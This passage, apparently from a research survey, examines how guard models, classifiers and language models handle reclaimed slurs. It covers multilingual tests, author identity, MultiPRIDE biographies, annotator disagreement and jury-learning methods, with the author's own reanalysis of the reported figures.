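The full prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms, and the model missed only slightly more hate speech. Unlike ShieldGemma's improvement, this can't be explained by leniency alone, because a model that had merely become more lenient would have missed many more hateful statements.

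One explanation for the difference is that a text usually shows whether its author is quoting something, but often doesn't show which group the author belongs to. The prompts also differed, because Chance and Chang gave definitions but no worked examples. Until someone tries worked examples on reclaimed slurs with a capable model, it won't be clear how much of the difference comes from not knowing the author's group.

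Wang and Song's results suggest that a model can recognise a quotation of hate speech and still flag it. MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations identified the sentences as quotations but gave the derogatory words as the reason for flagging them. The model seems to recognise what the speaker is doing but apply a stricter rule about which words may appear. A policy that explicitly permits such quotations might change that, but explaining again how quoting hate speech differs from endorsing it wouldn't.

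### Eleven languages

Most of this evidence is in English, but Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems in eleven languages, using HateCheck and its multilingual version. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, the guard model PolyGuard and two sizes of another guard model, Qwen3Guard. The hateful sentences contained no slurs, swear words or explicit insults. The harmless ones looked more like hate because they named groups, quoted hate speech or contained swearing. A system that relied on offensive vocabulary would therefore tend to rank the harmless sentences as more hateful than the hateful ones.

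The researchers measured how often a system gave a randomly chosen hateful sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system would score 1. They compared this with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences. This comparison slightly favours the systems, because ranking sentences doesn't require choosing a threshold. The word list doesn't produce scores to rank, so its column also shows balanced accuracy.

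| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, large | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

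The systems did reliably worse than native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. Three of the four exceptions were guard models in French, where the annotators had called 55% of the supposedly harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The English comparison is unusually demanding because HateCheck kept only sentences on which most annotators agreed, but the systems also did reliably worse in 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages.

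More capable models did better, but not in every language. The average across nine of the languages rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. It hardly changed in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew. Lack of training in those languages can't be the whole explanation, because PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both. The larger models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a much larger general-purpose model might do better in Arabic and Hindi.

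The false-alarm rates are misleading without the miss rates. The large Qwen3Guard flagged only 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences, fewer than in any other language, but missed 77.1% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, its highest false-alarm rate, and missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, its second-highest miss rate.

The test provides little evidence about reclaimed slurs, which appeared only in the English sentences. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of those. All three guard models were also built to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech on social media. Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest in arguing that moderation should be based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, since two of them founded a company that develops such systems and the third advises it. They used public data and released their code, so others can check the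 numbers.

Newer tests in other languages don't fill this gap. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers languages of Southeast Asia, leaves out reclaimed slurs because its designers found none in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai or the other languages they considered. Tests like HateCheck cover reclaimed slurs almost only in English. The Italian and Spanish posts in the 2026 competition are among the few sources of evidence for other languages.

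### Evidence from internal states

All these tests use a model's answers, which may not reflect everything it represents internally. Nobody seems to have tested whether models' internal states distinguish hostile uses of slurs from reclaimed ones.

The closest work studies posts about self-harm rather than slurs. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to recognise such posts from models' internal states. On a collection of 600 posts, probes on four small models ranked a self-harm post above another post 92% to 97% of the time. The information was clearest near the end of each model's processing. On a harder collection, the posts the probes missed were mostly figurative, or mentioned self-harm in connection with law, news or popular culture. The probes may therefore have relied partly on typical wording. That would be a serious weakness with slurs, because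 a reclaimed slur and a hostile one are the same word.

A convincing study of slurs would have to rule out such shortcuts. Researchers could train a probe on hostile and reclaimed uses of two slurs and test it on a third, matching the hostile and reclaimed posts for topic, emoji and hashtags. If the probe succeeded where the model's own answers failed, further training might correct those answers. If the probe also failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might not have learned the distinction or the posts might not contain enough information to make it.

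## What changes when the speaker is known

When the wording of a post doesn't show whether a slur is hostile, knowing who wrote it should help. Researchers have tested this by stating the author's group, and by supplying material that might reveal it, such as a biography or the previous message. People change their judgments a great deal when they learn the author's group. Models have gained much less from such information, although most of those tested were small or are now old.

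### The same texts with two authors

Dorn and colleagues built a collection of short texts, QueerReclaimLex, to measure how much the author's identity matters. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles gave non-binary pronouns. They picked tweets that contained slurs and seemed harmless in context, but that the classifier Detoxify scored as highly toxic. They turned 109 of these into templates by blanking out the slur, as in "intergenerational ___ friendships are soooo important". Then they filled each blank with eight words in turn, including "queer", the f-word and slurs for transgender people.

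Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per text, judged each text once as if an in-group author had written it and once as if an out-group author had. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second, so about two-thirds of the texts became harmful in their judgment when only the author changed.

This gap follows partly from how harm was defined. Some acts counted as harmful whoever committed them, such as making someone reasonably fear injury or defending an oppressive system. Others, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was out-group. But the annotators also considered how the author used the slur. In most of the in-group texts they called harmful, the author applied the slur to other people. They were more lenient towards out-group authors who quoted a slur, remembered hearing one or objected to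 one.

The annotators also disagreed more than the final labels suggest. Two annotators gave the same answer for 83% of texts with an in-group author and 69.5% with an out-group author, and the researchers then dropped 88 texts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless. "In-group" was also a loose category, since all four annotators who described themselves identified with "queer" but only two identified with the f-word.

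Other slurs may depend less on the author. When Chance and colleagues asked annotators whether a moderation system should report a post, the assumed author mattered more for the b-word and the f-word than for the n-word. For the n-word, annotators gave more weight to whether the use seemed derogatory. Once they considered a post derogatory, they tended to treat it the same way regardless of who had written it.

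### What the models did with the information

Dorn and colleagues tested Detoxify, Perspective API and three language models: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. All three language models are long out of date, so the results are now historical. Every prompt contained the definition of harm. A second version also stated whether the author was in-group or out-group, and a third added four worked examples with explanations.

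| Model and prompt | In-group precision | In-group recall | In-group F1 | Out-group precision | Out-group recall | Out-group F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no identity | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5, identity | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2, no identity | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
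| LLaMA 2, identity | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 2, identity and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mistral, no identity | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, identity | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

When GPT-3.5 was not told the author's identity, over 80% of the in-group texts it flagged were harmless. Stating the identity helped GPT-3.5 a little but did not help LLaMA 2. Worked examples helped both models considerably and doubled LLaMA 2's precision.

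The out-group scores are higher but less informative. If 82.4% of the tested texts were harmful, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.90, higher than any model's. When LLaMA 2 was told that the author was out-group, its recall rose from 0.54 to 0.80 while its precision fell slightly. It flagged more posts without getting better at picking the harmful ones, as if out-group authorship were itself evidence of harm.

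Some of the paper's summary statements don't match these results. Its conclusion states that F1 fell by 19.8% on average when models were told that the author was in-group. In the table, F1 rose for GPT-3.5, fell by 0.01 for LLaMA 2 and stayed the same for Mistral.

The abstract also reports that language models did worst on texts that show signs of an in-group author, such as "some of us", with an F1 of at most 0.24. But F1 falls automatically when few texts are harmful. The recall figures for these 464 texts are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 of the texts were harmful. A judge who caught all 15 and wrongly flagged a quarter of the others would still have an F1 of 0.21. When it wasn't told the author's identity, GPT-3.5 seems to have wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless texts. That is bad, but apparently no worse than it did on in-group texts in general.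 The models didn't benefit from the clue, but the scores don't show that the clue made them worse.

When the prompts gave no added context, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's harm scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators. The models' share fell as the prompts gave more context, which suggests that they used the added information.

### The best possible judge without the speaker

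Even an ideal reader will misjudge some posts if they can't tell who wrote them. Suppose a text is harmful when an out-group author posts it and harmless when an in-group author does, and that a share q of the people who post it are in-group.

1. A judge who sees only the text must treat all its authors alike.
2. If the judge lets the text pass, the verdict is wrong for every out-group author, a share of 1 − q.
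3. If the judge flags it, the verdict is wrong for every in-group author, a share of q.
4. If the judge flags it at random with probability p, the error rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is a weighted average of the other two rates, so it can't be lower than both.

Such a judge must therefore be wrong at least min(q, 1 − q) of the time, the smaller of the two shares. If q is 0.7, flagging the text is wrong 70% of the time and passing it is wrong 30% of the time. The judge does best by passing it every time, and no amount of training data will bring the error rate below 30%.

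The formula assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. If missing an attack is c times as bad as removing a friendly post, the judge should flag the post when c(1 − q) exceeds q. At q = 0.7, this happens once c exceeds about 2.3. The formula also assumes that people who know the author agree on the verdict.

Most importantly, q is the share of in-group authors among people who would write that particular text, so it changes with the wording. Suppose in-group authors write 95% of one set of posts and 45% of another set of the same size, or 70% overall. A judge who can tell the sets apart errs on 5% of the first and 45% of the second, an average of 25%, compared with 30% for a judge who can't. If the wording almost always reveals the author's group, the lowest possible error rate is close to zero and not knowing the author's identity hardly matters.

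In QueerReclaimLex, about 67% of the verdicts depended on whether the author was in-group. If in-group authors wrote each of those texts 70% of the time, even the best judge who didn't know who the author was would misjudge 0.67 × 0.3, or about 20%, of all posts. But the original tweets came from people who gave non-binary pronouns. Most of these people were probably in-group, so a judge who called all their tweets harmless would seldom have been wrong. No study here measured how often slurs across a whole platform come from in-group authors. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the current error comes from missing information and how much from models misreading the information they have.

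Chance and Chang told a model to assume an in-group author, which amounts to setting q to 1. This requires no information about anyone, but it means the model also treats hostile outsiders as in-group members.

### Author biographies in MultiPRIDE

MultiPRIDE, the 2026 competition on reclaimed LGBTQ words, also tested whether real profile information helps. The Italian and Spanish posts, but not the English ones, came with the author's short biography if there was one. Teams could enter a system that used only the post, one that also used the biography, or both. The organisers, Ferrando and colleagues, expected biographies to help, partly because similar information had greatly improved results in an earlier competition on detecting people's stance on a topic.

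The table compares the best entries. The score is the competition's averaged F1, and the last two columns are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Language | Information | Best score | Posts misjudged | Reclaimed posts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Post only | 0.898 | 44 of 725 | 110 of 139 |
| Italian | Post and biography | 0.902 | 44 of 725 | 117 of 139 |
| Spanish | Post only | 0.778 | 64 of 585 | 52 of 88 |
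| Spanish | Post and biography | 0.738 | 61 of 585 | 35 of 88 |

In Italian, the best system with biographies made the same number of mistakes as the best one without them. In Spanish, the best system with biographies made slightly fewer mistakes than the best one without them, but found far fewer reclaimed posts.

Different teams produced these systems, so comparing each team's own scores with and without biographies is more informative. Among the 24 entries with a score for both tasks, including the organisers' baselines, 9 improved with biographies and 15 got worse. The largest gain was 0.034 and the largest loss 0.155. Two of the gains are doubtful, because the overview lists exactly the same precision and recall for those entries as for another team's. Traina, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE*, found that biographies slightly improved their Italian model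 but lowered the scores of their multilingual one, by 0.005 in Italian and 0.065 in Spanish.

Many biographies contain nothing useful. One team blamed phrases such as "Music lover" and "Madrid", and the biography for one Spanish post with reclaimed language mentions only that its author is an architect in Popayán, Colombia. Others are almost as informative as a stated identity. In one, a woman calls herself a feminist, a leftist and, using a slur, a lesbian. About 92% of the Italian training posts that Crescenzi and colleagues examined had a biography, so a shortage of biographies can't explain the result. Adding biographies slightly improved their word-counting model in one internal test but made it worse in another and in the official test.

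The labels may also have limited what biographies could add. The overview mentions that biographies can help annotators but doesn't make clear whether the annotators saw them. If they judged only the posts, the labels record guesses made without knowing the author, and a system that used the biographies could have correct answers marked wrong.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, made the most direct attempt to use the speaker's identity. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to predict from each training post and biography whether the speaker belonged to the LGBTQ community or sided with it. The prediction was yes for about 40% of the posts in each language, although annotators had labeled only 19% of the Italian posts and 15% of the Spanish ones as reclaimed. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce these predictions and combined it with a second model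 for detecting reclaimed words.

The combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish on their development data, against 0.90 and 0.67 for an ordinary model that received the same posts and biographies. Tedeschini and Fasulo call the two equivalent. The differences weren't statistically significant, but five training runs of each are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Nobody checked DeepSeek's guesses against what the posts' authors said about themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what accurate information would have done.

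Adjusting the threshold at which a model labels a use as reclaimed can help about as much as the best use of biographies did, without any information about the author. Ganesh HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2026), in *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride*, raised F1 by 2 to 5 points by setting this threshold separately for each language. Separate thresholds make sense if reclaimed uses are more common in some languages than others, as they were in this dataset.

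### The surrounding conversation

Earlier messages can show the relationship between two people even if neither states their identity. But most systems still classify each comment without the conversation around it, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

An early experiment made this seem a minor problem. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of paid workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%). Workers who saw the context judged 9 of these toxic and 4 not toxic. For example, "Great argument!" is praise by itself but can be sarcastic after a comment that calls someone stupid.

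The 5.2% understates how much context matters for finding abuse, because most comments were harmless either way. Workers with context called 16 comments toxic, and workers without it missed 9 of those. But these numbers are small, and some of the changes may have occurred only because different people judged the comments.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues then labelled 20,000 more comments, half of them with context, and trained several classifiers. They found no evidence that context improved the classifiers, probably because so few comments depended on it. A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), had people label 10,000 posts both with and without the previous post. It aimed to train models to predict which posts need context, so that moderators would have to look up the conversation only for those.

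Later results vary with the kind of context. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists earlier studies in which article titles, usernames or previous comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points, but notes that generic context often made no difference or made results worse. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested language models on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments on YouTube and TikTok videos. Adding a two-sentence description of the video raised recall by 0.12 on average and F1 by up to 0.10. The description helped models identify what a comment was about, which is easier than working out whether its author belongs to a group.

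Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, come closer to the question of who is speaking to whom. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, including Muslims, women and LGBTQ people, and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless versions of the comments before and after each one. This context tended to shift annotators' verdicts toward toxic for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and toward harmless for statements about the other groups.

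Existing moderation tools matched the verdicts of in-group annotators on 63.6% of all posts, but on only 59.6% of those with a conversation. About 60% of the posts were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have done about as well on posts with a conversation. A Llama model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on the in-group verdicts beat every existing tool, by 5.5% overall and by 9% on posts with a conversation. The existing tools were given the conversations, so they did poorly partly because they hadn't learned to use them, and training on in-group verdicts helped. The conversations were artificial, though, and the study didn't report separate results for reclaimed slurs.

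### Costs of finding out

If a platform guesses authors' identities from their profiles, the guesses have to be quite accurate to be of any use. Suppose 1,000 people post the same text, which is harmful only when outsiders post it, and 700 of them are in-group. Without identities, the best policy is to allow every post, which makes 300 mistakes. If the guesses are right for three-quarters of the people in each group, acting on them makes 250 mistakes. If 800 of the authors are in-group, allowing every post makes only 200 mistakes, and acting on the guesses still makes 250.

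The guess also changes who suffers from the mistakes. In the first example, leaving every post up removes no friendly posts, while acting on the guess removes 175. Those would come from group members whose profiles don't fit the model's stereotype of a member. A gay man who writes only about football would lose posts that a man with a rainbow flag in his profile could keep. Stereotyping can also harm outsiders, because a model that treats any slur from an outsider as an attack, as LLaMA 2 nearly did, would remove posts that quote a slur to object to it.

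Asking authors to declare their group avoids guessing, but anyone can lie, and many honest people won't answer. Suppose half of the 700 in-group authors stay silent and a fifth of the 300 outsiders lie. If the platform passes only posts by people who claim membership, it removes 350 friendly posts and lets through 60 hostile ones. That makes 410 mistakes, compared with 300 if it passed every post. It would do better to pass the silent authors' posts too, since most of those authors are in-group, but then it would pass every post, just as it could without the declarations.

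Dorn and colleagues point out that publicly classifying someone as transgender or non-binary can cause harm, especially to people who hide it for their safety. A rule that favours people who declare their identity pressures those who hide it to reveal it or have their posts removed.

Tedeschini and Fasulo name privacy, consent, stereotyping and misclassification as risks of their method. They tried to limit these risks by using DeepSeek's guesses only in training and not reporting results for individuals. Those precautions are reasonable in research, but a platform that ran the finished system would still be searching every author's biography for signs of their sexuality or gender, even if it never displayed the result.

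Platforms can sometimes learn more about q without identifying anyone. If 95% of the people who post in a forum for transgender people are transgender, a moderator who allows an ambiguous greeting there will be wrong at most about 5% of the time. The forum's members may also know who the regulars are. This works less well on an open feed, where posts reach strangers and the moderator knows little about who writes them.

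## Disagreement among the people who judge

Even if a platform knew who had written every post, someone would still have to decide which posts were insulting. Researchers increasingly ask members of the group that a slur targets, assuming they can tell whether it is meant as a greeting or an attack. But when Chance and colleagues asked members of the same group about the same posts, their answers agreed only slightly more than random answers would, and on some questions no more.

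### Twenty-one annotators and 300 posts

Their collection, IYKYK, supplied the 300 posts, 100 for each slur, for the later audit of moderation systems. Chance and colleagues chose them from about 12,000 posts on Twitter and from existing collections of hate speech. They recruited annotators through the networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Twenty-one people finished the task. Going by the label counts, six judged the n-word, six the f-word and nine the b-word. The annotators received no training and had instructions to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community.

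Each annotator answered seven questions about every post. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclamation is it, if the author is in-group? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Whom does the slur target? | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| In what context does the slur appear (quotation, sarcasm and so on)? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
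| Is there a second such context? (optional) | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Should a system report it, if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a system report it, if the author is out-group? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Annotators agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, though even there alpha never exceeded 0.33. They had particular trouble choosing between pride reclamation, insular reclamation and neither. All of them gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of posts, and that answer was almost always "neither". Merging the two kinds of reclamation raised the share to between 11% and 13%. This is no better than chance for the n-word, which annotators judged to be reclaimed in about 73% of individual answers, because six people answering at random at that rate would be unanimous about 15% of the time.

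Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. They defined "derogatory" as expressing a low opinion, but added that it can include mock impoliteness, which by most accounts does not express a low opinion. Two annotators who both recognised an insult as friendly could therefore have disagreed about whether it was derogatory.

The sample is small and unusual. Its six members know a lot about AI, some speak English as a second language, and a different six might have produced noticeably different figures. Chance and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise. They were testing the assumption that belonging to a community is enough to produce reliable labels, and even an unrepresentative group can be a counterexample.

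### What the assumed author changed

The next table shows how often annotators wanted a system to report a post, calculated from the label counts. It also shows the average gap between Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Report, in-group author | Report, out-group author | Gap from Perspective API, in-group | Gap from Perspective API, out-group |
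|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| N-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Chance and colleagues concluded that the assumed author mattered least for the n-word, partly from how often a statistical model used each fact when it predicted the annotators' answers. That frequency is a poor guide to how much difference a fact makes. The counts suggest otherwise, since the assumed author shifted the annotators' answers most for the n-word, by 30 percentage points.

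When an out-group author used the n-word, annotators were almost evenly divided overall on whether to report the posts, and they agreed about which ones to report slightly less than expected by chance. This could happen if they were applying general rules instead of reacting to individual posts. If three of the six annotators wanted every such post reported and the other three wanted none reported, every post would split them three to three. Alpha would then be about −0.2, even though each annotator was perfectly consistent.

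When an annotator thought a post quoted the n-word, the answer was 56 percentage points more likely to depend on the author's group than for a post discussing identity, while for the b-word it was 14 points less likely. These estimates are rough because there were so few annotators, but they suggest that some Black annotators don't think quoting the n-word excuses its use by people who aren't Black.

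The gaps from Perspective API aren't error rates, because its score was not meant to be the share of people who would report a post. Comparing the in-group and out-group columns is safer, since the score is the same whoever the author is. For the n-word, the score was far from what annotators wanted for in-group authors and close to what they wanted for out-group authors. The close match may mean little, because Perspective API gave every post with the n-word a score of at least 0.40, and a program that gave them all 0.66 would have had gaps of at least 0.42 for in-group authors and 0.12 for out-group authors.

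The individual mismatches are easier to interpret. Perspective API gave high scores to a post that paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname and to "I'm a big black b-word and I love it!" It scored some plain insults far lower than the annotators did, including one that told a "b-word" she had never played sports.

### Seven interviews

Chance and colleagues interviewed seven of the annotators for 15 to 30 minutes each. One, who is trans, did not reclaim the f-word and thought it belonged more to gay men who aren't trans. The study counted anyone in the LGBTQ community as in-group, but by this annotator's account the f-word was out-group language. Another annotator had grown up with slurs that reflected class and caste, and found the English f-word "chic" by comparison.

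Both people interviewed about the b-word first knew it as an insult to women and came across friendly uses later, through college, social media and other communities. One described seeing a deadpan line, given without context, that might have been about women of colour, and thinking "this could be nothing or hate speech".

The two volunteers interviewed about the n-word agreed that only Black people should use it. One had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. The other pointed out that even in-group uses can put people down, for instance by class. Seven volunteers are too few to show how much each of these influences matters, but their accounts help explain how two members of one community could disagree about the same post.

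### Why other collections show more agreement

The collections from the last chapter look more reassuring, at least in part.

| Study | Question | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dorn and colleagues | Is it harmful, if the author is in-group? | 0.80 |
| Dorn and colleagues | Is it harmful, if the author is out-group? | 0.60 |
| Ferrando and colleagues, Italian | Is the term reclaimed? | 0.60 |
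| Ferrando and colleagues, Spanish | Is the term reclaimed? | 0.30 |
| Ferrando and colleagues, English | Is the term reclaimed? | 0.16 |
| Chance and colleagues, three slurs | Is the slur reclaimed, in either way? | −0.03 to 0.21 |

The top two figures are hard to reconcile with the raw agreement that Dorn and colleagues report. Their annotators could answer "harmful", "harmless" or "uncertain", and two of them gave the same answer for 83% of texts with an in-group author. Two people who use three answers in similar proportions will agree by chance at least a third of the time, so an ordinary kappa could not exceed about 0.75. If both called about 15% of the texts harmful and nearly all the rest harmless, kappa would be about 0.35. The researchers may have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one annotator is uncertain. Either way, the difference from IYKYK is probably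 smaller than it looks.

Some difference likely remains, and the definition of harm would explain much of it. Under Dorn and colleagues' definition, most acts counted as harmful only if the author was out-group, so anyone who followed it would pass most in-group posts, whatever they felt about them. Chance and colleagues asked whether people would want a post reported and gave no definition of hate speech, so two annotators could interpret a post the same way and still answer differently. Definitions don't guarantee agreement, though, since IYKYK's annotators had definitions of both kinds of reclamation and still couldn't apply them consistently.

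It also isn't clear whether Dorn and colleagues measured agreement before or after they dropped the 88 texts with opposite verdicts. Removing 88 complete disagreements from 872 texts would raise raw agreement from 70% to 78%.

The choice of texts matters too. HateCheck's annotators agreed almost perfectly because its designers kept only sentences with an obvious answer. Nearly half of IYKYK's posts come from the deliberately tricky DynaHate, but those posts don't seem to have caused the disagreement. According to Chance and Chang, they make up 65 of the 100 b-word posts, 44 of the n-word posts and 32 of the f-word posts, yet agreement was generally highest for the b-word, though three slurs are too few for a firm conclusion.

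Ferrando and colleagues asked all the MultiPRIDE annotators the same question, so its wording can't explain why agreement varied so much between languages. The Italian posts were probably easier, because several spellings in them were almost always or almost never reclaimed. Correcting for chance also lowers the agreement score when one answer is rare, and the majority called 19% of the Italian posts reclaimed but only 9% of the English ones. If individual annotators used the label about that often, two of them would have given the same answer for roughly 88% of the Italian posts and 87% of the English ones. They probably used it more often than the majority did, which would make the English figure lower. Even with an alpha of 0.16, the English annotators agreed that most posts were "not reclaimed", but they seldom agreed on which ones were reclaimed.

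MultiPRIDE's organisers tried to balance each group of annotators between LGBTQ people and others, whereas IYKYK used only members of the targeted group. Agreement in English was poor in both, so restricting the judges to the targeted group evidently doesn't produce a consensus by itself.

### How beliefs affect the labels

Beliefs may divide judges more than group membership does. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were hostile to Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. The participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes such as racial resentment, support for free speech and attachment to tradition.

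People who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Black participants found them slightly more offensive than White participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. Racist beliefs accounted for about a quarter of the variation between people, and race for about 1%. Because participants reported their beliefs after rating the posts, the ratings may have influenced some of those answers.

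The pattern reversed for the posts in African American English, but it was much weaker. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, and Black and White participants didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found them.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English that contained the n-word with the "-a" ending as significantly more racist than other annotators did. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people regard any mention of race as racist. The majority label for such a post therefore depends partly on its annotators' politics. The researchers asked for personal opinions, which leaves more room for beliefs than a strict policy would, but they note that annotators in earlier work disagreed widely even when given a definition of hate speech.

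### One split vote, three ways to train

When a majority vote decides the label, a model learns nothing about the people who were outvoted. The main ways to keep that information are to train the model to predict the share of people who would object, or to predict what each person would say.

Suppose 20 annotators judge the greeting "Yo, my n-word, missed you", and 13 call it harmful. Those 13 include only one of the four Black annotators, but 12 of the other 16.

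A majority label marks the greeting as harmful, so training pushes the model's output, p, towards 1, exactly as it would for a death threat that all 20 people judged harmful.

To teach a model the spread of judgments instead, developers use the share of objectors, s, as the training target. A common penalty for a prediction p is −[s ln p + (1 − s) ln(1 − p)], which is smallest when p equals s. Here the model learns to predict 0.65 for the greeting, which shows a moderator that people disagree about it but not who objects.

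A model of individual annotators treats the 20 votes as 20 separate examples, each labelled with the person who cast it. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built such a model much as a film service predicts which films a customer will like. It combines a representation of the text with one of the annotator and one of the annotator's groups. To judge a new post, it works as follows:

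1. Someone decides who should sit on a jury of 12, for example eight Black jurors and four others.
2. The system draws real annotators from the dataset to fill those seats.
3. It predicts each juror's verdict on the new post and counts the votes.
4. It repeats this with many other juries of the same composition and reports the typical verdict, along with how often the juries differed.

If the model predicts the same division over a similar greeting, a quarter of the Black jurors and three-quarters of the others will vote "harmful". A jury of eight Black members and four others then produces 8 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.75 = 5 votes for "harmful" on average, so it usually lets the greeting pass, though about 16% of such juries would have a majority against it. With four Black jurors and eight others, the average is 7 votes and the greeting usually counts as harmful.

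The method therefore makes the choice of judges explicit, but someone still has to choose them. The method also adds no information about the speaker, because it learned from the judgments of people who saw only the text.

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on a dataset in which 17,280 people had rated comments from 0 to 4 for toxicity. An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and by 1.12 for Black annotators. The new model's predictions were off by 0.61 overall and 0.65 for Black annotators. They then asked 18 community moderators to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, the share of non-White jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the dataset, and these juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

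### Whether demographic facts predict a judgment

A version of Gordon and colleagues' model that was given annotators' groups but not their individual identities made predictions that were off by 0.81 points. Group information therefore helped a little, but much less than information about individuals.

Later work casts doubt even on the small gain. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 annotators. The judgments came from five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. They gave the model each text alone, with the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or with a number that identified the annotator.

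For annotators in the training data, demographic facts somewhat improved the model's predictions on new texts, and the annotator's identifying number improved them much more. Adding demographic facts to the number improved the predictions almost no further. For annotators outside the training data, neither kind of information improved predictions over using the text alone.

Predictions had improved mainly for annotators with a unique combination of attributes. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had learned how particular people answer, and hardly anything about how women or Hispanic people answer. Gordon and colleagues' group version used even more attributes, so part of its gain might have the same cause.

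This doesn't show that being gay is irrelevant to how someone judges the f-word. Orlikowski and colleagues used broad attributes and mostly ordinary texts, and they cite earlier work that found the strongest effects of identity when the text concerned the annotator's own group. IYKYK's 2026 results show that group members disagree with one another, but no outsiders judged the same posts, so the results don't show whether members differ from outsiders on average.

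### What the disagreement shows

One could conclude that there is nothing for a model to learn. If six Black annotators make the same assumption about the author and still agree no better than chance on whether the n-word is reclaimed, the majority's answer for a given post is close to random, and a model's failure to reproduce it would not be a misunderstanding.

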